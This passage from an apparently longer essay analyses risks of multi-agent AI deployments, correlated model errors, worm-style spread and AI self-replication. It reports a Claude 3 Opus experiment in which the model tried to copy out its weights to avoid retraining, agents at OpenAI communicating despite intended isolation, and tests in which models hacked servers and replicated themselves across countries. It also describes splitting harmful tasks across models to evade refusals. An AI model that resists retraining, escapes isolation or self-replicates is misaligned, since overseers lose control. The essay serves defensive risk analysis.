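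*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy groups of agents, describes how an ordinary mistake can spread when one agent passes it on in a message and the next accepts it as valid. Mistakes spread more easily when agents write to each other in ordinary language, which gives them more ways to express a mistake. A form with fields only for the order number and refund amount is safer because it limits what can pass between agents, as a narrower pipe would. Agents also tend to lose track of the system's overall goal, so an error can pass through several of them unchecked. Making each agent more reliable leaves fewer errors to spread.

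Shared weights are harder to deal with because a failure can affect several agents without anything passing between them. If all eight run the same model, an email that fools one will probably fool the others too, just as eight tanks made from one bad batch of steel share the same weakness. The attacker still has to send the email to each shop, but that takes almost no effort.

Connections between AI systems also accumulate. In the typical AI developer that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public documents, reviewers assess code changes one at a time, and nobody checks their combined effect. They warn that routine work can gradually make safeguards less independent. An engineer who gives two agents a shared folder to save an afternoon's work may have connected them enough that they are effectively one deployment.

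### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models is the obvious way to avoid a shared fault. It helps, but not nearly as much as independent failures would.

Copies of one model add very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely the errors of forecasting agents matched when they ran on the same model. The average correlation was 0.68, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If ρ is the correlation, n agents are worth

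n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten agents are therefore worth about 1.4. The formula never exceeds 1/ρ, so even a million copies would be worth less than 1.5.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about financial markets. When agents share errors and each agent's actions affect the prices the others respond to, adding agents does not average the errors away.

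Different models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

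Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Counting suppliers can therefore overstate a system's diversity, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns.

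Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of this difference is harmless, because good recruiters would also agree about the weakest applicants. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is more likely to be rejected by the others too.

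Shared errors also make one model a less reliable check on another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade each other's answers, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

Voting has a similar weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The comparison slightly favours the single model, since nobody knows for certain which model is best until after the test. Even so, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, which makes it hard for a vote to correct them.

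Software engineers encountered the problem of shared failures long before language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote their own versions of the same missile-launch program. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and ran the 48 programs that passed the entry tests on a million inputs each. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Changing the model can't fix that kind of common cause.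 If a shop's refund policy is unclear, for example, every agent that reads it may misunderstand it in the same way.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three that voted failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. This is a worthwhile improvement for very little money, but if the failures had been independent, an average group of three would have failed less than once in a million inputs.

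*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the gain was below 30 per cent of that expected. Using different models mattered much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

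People and AI can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers caught only six of the 116 that the automated check missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16, based on their overall refusal rate. A company that multiplies the two failure rates will therefore overestimate its protection.

*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) discusses an investment system with 21 agents that each build a portfolio by a different method. It warns that if all the agents share one language model, their apparent variety could become "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and combining them with ordinary programs that follow fixed rules. Ordinary programs are particularly useful for a shop, because a payment service that enforces the $50 refund limit does not share the language model's errors.

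### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

A company can't assume that several limited models are safe together just because none of them can do serious harm alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that an attacker can divide a task, giving the difficult but innocent parts to a strong, well-behaved model and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that will do them. In their experiments, such combinations produced hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone.

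The models in that study are now old, but the problem does not depend on their faults. The strong model never has to produce anything malicious, so training it to refuse harmful requests may not help. The finding also weakens the inability argument in a safety case, because two safety cases can each correctly show that a model lacks a dangerous ability even if the two models have it when used together.

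Jones and colleagues called for testing combinations of models as well as single models. In their study, a human attacker combined the models. Later work has considered what happens when agents combine their own abilities.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first arise from a group of narrower agents. In the paper's example, one agent divides up the work of producing a financial report, another finds the company's filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze them. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone.

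Tomašev and colleagues expect groups of AI agents to form for economic reasons, because a specialist is often good enough and costs less than a leading general model. This complicates Drexler's proposal to rely on many separate services instead of one general agent. If the services can find, hire and instruct one another, together they may act as the general agent he hoped to avoid. People might not notice at first, because there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and watching for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily.

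METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents communicated and acted together even though the company meant to keep them isolated.

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because people can monitor messages between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model. They propose dividing agents into compartments. An agent that runs code could send requests to one that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway. If activity rose suddenly, automatic brakes would slow or pause the agents.

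The argument is convincing where one organisation controls all the channels, as a company can with its own agents. It is weaker on the open internet, where agents from many owners can find other ways to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues concede that every channel to the outside world could leak, and that agents might send more requests than human reviewers can check. They also say their layers of defence will be robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. The evidence on shared errors makes that condition doubtful for layers that rely on similar models.

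### How cloud services contain a fault

Engineers can stop one fault in a large online service from reaching every customer by running many complete copies of the system, called cells, instead of a single large one. The cells do not depend on one another. Each has its own servers and database and serves a fixed group of customers, and a simple program called a router sends each request to the right cell. If 20 cells serve equal numbers of customers, a fault that stays inside one cell affects 5 per cent of customers.

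When the service grows, the engineers add another cell instead of enlarging the existing ones. Each cell therefore has a maximum size, and the engineers can test how it behaves at that size before customers depend on it.

All the cells usually run the same software, so a bad update could be a common cause of failure. Engineers therefore update one cell first and wait before updating the rest. If the new version fails, they can stop after it has affected 5 per cent of customers. This does not help with a fault that is already in every cell, such as code that mishandles a particular date. The router is another weak point, as is any shared login service. Cells also cost more to run, because each needs its own spare capacity.

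One customer's requests can crash every server that handles them. Suppose eight servers are arranged in four fixed pairs, and each customer uses one pair. A customer like this would cut off everyone on the same pair, a quarter of all customers. But eight servers can form 28 different pairs. If the engineers spread customers evenly across all 28, only one customer in 28 loses both servers. The others still have at least one working server, provided that the remaining servers can handle the load.

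The software company could run its eight shops' agents as cells, each with its own password, notes and refund account. It could also try a new model in one shop for a week before giving it to the others. The agents would still share weights, so a hostile email that worked on one might work on all eight, but each success would expose only one shop's money and records. Staff would probably want a master login for maintaining all eight cells. That login would need the strictest protection because it would connect the cells, as the large header connected the tubes in the *Norway*'s boiler.

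## Software that copies itself or spreads

A company may divide its agents into cells so that a fault stays in the cell where it began, but this won't contain a program that copies itself to other computers or an agent that can install its own model elsewhere. Kletz's advice relies on a leak being unable to release more than the plant holds, and that limit doesn't apply to software that can copy itself.

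### What stored energy has and software lacks

The tank at Loy-Lange could do its damage only once. The explosion used up the available energy in the water, and the blast weakened as it spread.

Copying software leaves the original intact, so a single copy can become any number. A copy works as well on another continent as in the next room. Each copy draws its electricity from the computer it runs on, so Haddon's advice to gather less energy helps little.

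Fire is the closest physical comparison to software that copies itself or spreads. The size of a forest fire depends on how much dry wood it can reach, and hardly at all on the size of the match that started it.

### The Slammer worm

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer began infecting computers that ran a Microsoft database program. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it was 376 bytes long, about five lines of text, and infected at least 75,000 machines. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the machines it could infect.

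The 75,000 copies of the Slammer worm totaled about 28 megabytes, roughly the size of ten phone photographs. Slammer had no instructions to damage anything, but its copies sent so many messages in search of new computers to infect that they clogged networks. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of their data-entry terminals.

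Network staff responded quickly by the standards of the time, and within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's messages. This relieved the congestion but didn't limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. Sites could have limited the spread by installing the patch that Microsoft had released before anyone publicly announced the flaw. Most could also have applied least privilege to their networks by keeping the channel that Slammer attacked closed, since it carried little important traffic.

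Slammer was also badly written. Moore and colleagues found two mistakes in the code that chose its targets, and many copies could never reach large parts of the internet. A program with very little ability can therefore spread widely if enough machines share a weakness.

The growth of a worm that picks its targets at random follows a simple equation:

new infections per second = k × N × (1 − N/V)

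Here N is the number of infected machines, V is the number that were vulnerable at the start, and k is the rate at which each copy makes new ones when nearly every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. At first N/V is close to zero and the growth is exponential. Once half the vulnerable machines have the worm, half of the attempts that would have succeeded are wasted on machines that already have it. (Slammer slowed down even sooner, because it ran out of network capacity.)

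The part of the equation that resembles an inventory is V, the number of vulnerable machines, which are owned by thousands of organisations. Speed affects the total number of infections much less than V does. Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001, took 37 minutes to double but infected more than 359,000 machines, over four times the number that Moore and colleagues counted for Slammer.

### How much a smaller start helps

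If the number of copies doubles every T seconds, the time it takes to grow from N0 copies to N is

t = T × log2(N / N0)

A worm that starts with 1,000 copies needs about ten doublings to reach a million machines, and one that starts with a single copy needs about 20. Cutting the amount of hazardous material in a chemical plant by 99.9 per cent would make the plant much safer, but the same cut in a worm's starting copies delays its spread by only about ten doublings.

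How much time ten doublings give defenders depends on the doubling time, T. At Slammer's early rate, ten doublings take 85 seconds, which is too short for defenders to act. If each doubling takes three days, ten take a month, and defenders can do a lot in that time. Slowing the copying is therefore a better aim than starting with fewer copies, because doubling T doubles the total time available.

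Starting with fewer copies has another advantage, because a single copy may fail before it reproduces. Suppose each copy makes 1.5 new ones on average, with the number varying at random (a Poisson distribution). A chain that starts from one copy then dies out about 42 per cent of the time. If there are ten starting copies, all ten chains die out only about once in 6,000 times. A company that runs fewer copies also has fewer chances of a first escape. The starting number therefore affects whether an outbreak happens much more than how big it gets.

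### Getting the reproduction number below one

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new copies that each existing copy makes. If R is above one, each generation is larger than the last until targets run short. If R is below one, each generation is smaller, and the expected total is

N0 + N0 × R + N0 × R² + … = N0 / (1 − R)

With R at 0.9, 1,000 initial copies lead to 10,000 in all, while a single copy leads to ten. The total is again proportional to the starting amount, as with a tank, so minimising works again. Reducing R further below one is also worthwhile, since each original copy leads to 100 in all at 0.99 but only two at 0.5.

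To see which limits could lower R, it helps to split it into three parts:

R = c × p × d

where c is the number of machines that a copy tries each day, p is the chance that an attempt produces a working copy, and d is the number of days before somebody removes the copy. Suppose each copy tries ten machines a day, one attempt in 50 succeeds, and the copy lasts ten days. Then R is 2. Halving any one of the three brings it down to 1, and halving two brings it down to 0.5. (Ten days is the median time that companies take to detect an intruder, according to a security report cited by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.)

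Limits on access mostly lower p. A stolen password is less useful if it opens only one machine, and a copy can't install itself on a machine that refuses its connection. Limits on compute can lower c, because an agent with a small token budget has to stop after a few attempts. They can also lower p, since a model can't run on a machine without enough memory. Monitoring lowers d.

However, a company's limits apply only on its own systems. If an agent gets a copy running on a stranger's server, the agent's token budget and list of permissions don't apply to the copy, and R then depends on how well strangers protect their machines. A company can make the first escape much less likely and stop its own machines from becoming good hosts, but it can't set R for the rest of the internet.

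Across the whole population of targets, the calculation resembles the one for vaccination. If a share v of the targets is immune, R falls to R × (1 − v), which is below one when v is greater than 1 − 1/R. To bring R below one, more than half the machines must be immune if R starts at 2, and more than four-fifths if it starts at 5.

A single patch made a machine immune to the Slammer worm. A worm directed by a language model can try a different attack on each machine, so a machine is immune only if it has no weakness that the model can find. The share of machines immune to such a worm will probably be much smaller than the share that were immune to Slammer.

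### What the tests have found

Researchers have tested whether AI models could spread in this way, usually by telling them to. RepliBench, a set of tests published by Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025, divides the job into 20 families of tasks, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. RepliBench reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20. These scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of its attempts at a task would pass it about half the time.

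Models improved quickly on these tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. The institute still thought the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Testing the stages one at a time overstates a model's chances, because a real attempt has to get through all of them. If the stages are independent, a model that passes each of four stages 60 per cent of the time passes all four only 13 per cent of the time.

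Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, ran the stages together. Their models had to break into a deliberately weak server and leave a working copy of a language model on it. The results include the following:

| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
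| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (downloadable) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (downloadable) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Qwen models copied their own weights. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention after the first instruction.

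At a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy needs only four suitable targets to bring R above one. Such targets are rare, however, which is a better reason for reassurance than the success rate. Each server in the experiment had a single, easy weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add, and the models didn't have to find the servers on the open internet. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck would be finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough.

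*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) used a larger network of 33 machines, all with common security flaws. The researchers released a worm directed by a small downloadable model and let it run for seven days without intervening, repeating the test 15 times. On average it spread to 20.4 of the machines, and in its longest chain it copied itself through seven generations. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Its average growth works out to about one doubling every day and a half, thousands of times slower than Slammer's.

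*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported tests that Anthropic ran on cheaper hardware. A larger downloadable model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

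Gregory Kurtzer, a software executive, objected that Anthropic had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote in a post quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. He is right that the result shows little about how often a model would get into a protected device. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound and say they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But missing passwords are a realistic weakness. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic chose TV boxes and smart appliances because their security is typically poor.

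*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gave a more sceptical assessment, rating the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it considered pointed in opposite directions. It covers only models available up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement. Its concern that laboratory tests may not predict real deployments applies equally to the newer work, but there is no longer any doubt that a model can complete the whole process on easy targets.

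There is less evidence on whether a model would try to copy itself without being told. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without those documents. The behaviour therefore seems to need an unusual trigger. That is only partly comforting, since criminals already release ordinary worms and could tell a model to spread.

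### What still slows the spread

The weight file for Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times the size of Slammer. Sending it takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit a second and more than a day at ten megabits a second. Air and colleagues list large file transfers among the signs that could reveal a self-copying agent. A shop would probably notice a transfer this large, but companies that run AI models routinely move files of this size.

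Because a model's weights are a large file, a developer can slow any attempt to copy them out by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic included such limits in the ASL-3 protections it introduced in 2025. Like the narrow tubes in Thurston's boilers, these limits still let the contents escape, but slowly enough for somebody to stop the leak.

The hardware is expensive too. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100 chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, while the smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100 chip at $1 to $2 an hour. Most servers on the internet don't have chips like these. Cheaper machines can run a model, but very slowly. Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, the 5,000 tokens that the shop's agent uses for an ordinary email would take more than three and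 a half hours.

To rent hardware, an agent has to pay for it and get past the provider's identity checks. The shop's $5,000 refund account would cover an A100 for at least three months, so giving an agent access to money also gives it access to compute. The shop arranged for the payment service to refund only the card used for the purchase, so the agent can't spend the money on hardware.

Identity checks may be a weaker barrier than they look. The AI Security Institute found that the best models did better at simplified versions of getting money and compute than at installing themselves and staying in place. A worm that steals its computing power doesn't face the checks, and Guan and colleagues point out that each new infection then costs the attacker nothing.

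### Why a larger model can be harder to steal

These obstacles complicate the advice to use a smaller model. A small model usually has fewer dangerous abilities, but it is easier to copy and can run on more machines.

The weights take up roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each one. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, that is 5 terabytes, which takes 11 hours to send at one gigabit a second. Merely holding the weights in memory would take at least 63 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Saxton's model, with a billion parameters stored at half a byte each, is a file of 768 megabytes and runs on a home computer that costs less than a tank of petrol. (It also switched on a garage light that does not exist.)

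A large model's size protects mainly against escape over a network. It does little to stop an employee with a hard drive, since one large drive can hold 5 terabytes. A strong model also doesn't have to copy itself to cause an outbreak. It can install a smaller model instead, as Opus 4.6 did with Qwen.

An agent might not need to copy any model weights to spread. *Personality self-replicators*, a forum post about agents such as OpenClaw, points out that a few text files of about 50 kilobytes define each of these agents. An agent could send the files to another computer, where they would direct whatever model was available. If the copy used a commercial model, the model's developer could stop it by closing the account, but no single company could stop a copy that used a downloaded model.

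If the shop runs a small model on its own computer, anybody who breaks in could steal the weights. This hardly matters if anybody can download the model, because a thief gains nothing by stealing it. It matters more if the company has trained the model for a sensitive job. A model that is both small and very capable is the most worrying case, and better algorithms are steadily making such models possible.

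### When anyone can download the weights

Publishing a model's weights gives up most of this control. Withdrawing the file later doesn't remove the copies already downloaded, and one remaining copy is enough to make more. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring the file from its own machine.

The best downloadable models are also only months behind the best closed ones. Using outside data from 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at about four months on a general set of benchmarks and at no more than eight months on tests of the longest task a model can complete.

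A developer that withholds a model with dangerous cyber skills can therefore expect a downloadable equivalent in roughly half a year, unless other developers hold back too. The AI Security Institute calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the strong model to repair their systems. Those repairs could considerably reduce the number of vulnerable machines, though many TV boxes will never get an update. As with the ten doublings, the limit gives people time, and its value depends on how well they use it.

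Withholding the weights also lets the developer shut down the shop's agent if it starts attacking other companies, because the agent then runs on the developer's servers. Guan and colleagues note that refusals and usage limits on commercial services have no effect on a worm that brings its own model.

### Is biosafety a better model?

Laboratories that study microbes have always dealt with hazards that multiply. American laboratories use four biosafety levels, which depend mainly on the organism and what researchers do with it. At level 1, staff can work with harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, which is for viruses such as Ebola, they wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the viruses inside sealed cabinets.

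A chemical company can avoid some duties by keeping less than 2,500 pounds of chlorine, but live Ebola virus must stay in biosafety level 4 however small the amount. American rules on dangerous biological agents likewise exempt small amounts of toxins such as ricin, which can't reproduce, but set no minimum for live viruses and bacteria.

Most of the extra safeguards in a level-4 laboratory are added-on protection, but biologists have also tried something closer to inherent safety. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the risks of moving genes between species. The conference's summary statement, by Paul Berg and colleagues, recommended combining physical containment with biological barriers, such as bacteria that can't survive outside the laboratory. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss then created a strain of *E. coli* that depended on nutrients it could not get in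 the human gut.

If somebody spilled a flask of this strain, trillions of cells could escape, but they would leave almost no descendants. The design reduces R instead of N0. Like Watt's low-pressure engine, it had a drawback. The weakened bacteria were awkward to grow.

An agent can have a similar dependence. If the shop's agent uses a model on the developer's servers and needs a new credential every fifteen minutes, a copy of its files elsewhere soon stops working. A downloaded model doesn't depend on its developer for anything, and anyone who has the weights can try to remove a restriction by fine-tuning. A developer who publishes a model can come closest to releasing a weakened strain by filtering the training data.

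Weakened bacteria can sometimes mutate and regain the abilities they lost. Software that copies itself exactly avoids this. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can replicate and evolve, and that selection lowers their mutation rates. Unlike any organism, a language model can lower its own mutation rate to zero, which may limit its evolution. Hintze also judges that large models cannot yet feasibly reproduce by training their offspring.

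Copies can improve without any change to their weights. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies, and the success rate for setting up the model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels. The AI levels tie the strength of protection to what a model can do rather than to how many copies are running. This is right for protecting weights, because a thief needs only one copy. The ability to replicate was at first one of the triggers for ASL-3. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer delays a release.

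This is an odd thing to drop from a scheme based on biosafety, since reproduction is the main reason to handle germs differently from chlorine. One argument for dropping it is that a model that can install copies but can't break into well-defended machines will have a low R, though the 2026 tests weaken that argument.

Biosafety seems to me the better guide to protecting weights, and to any agent that can run code on machines outside its owner's control. It fits other deployments less well. A level-4 laboratory keeps its virus away from the public, whereas a developer can lock up the weights and still let millions of people use the model. Microbiologists usually know from past infections what an organism does, while a developer may not know what a new model can do. Most of the harm a company has to worry about doesn't involve copying, as when PocketOS lost its database to a single agent that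 had not copied itself or spread.
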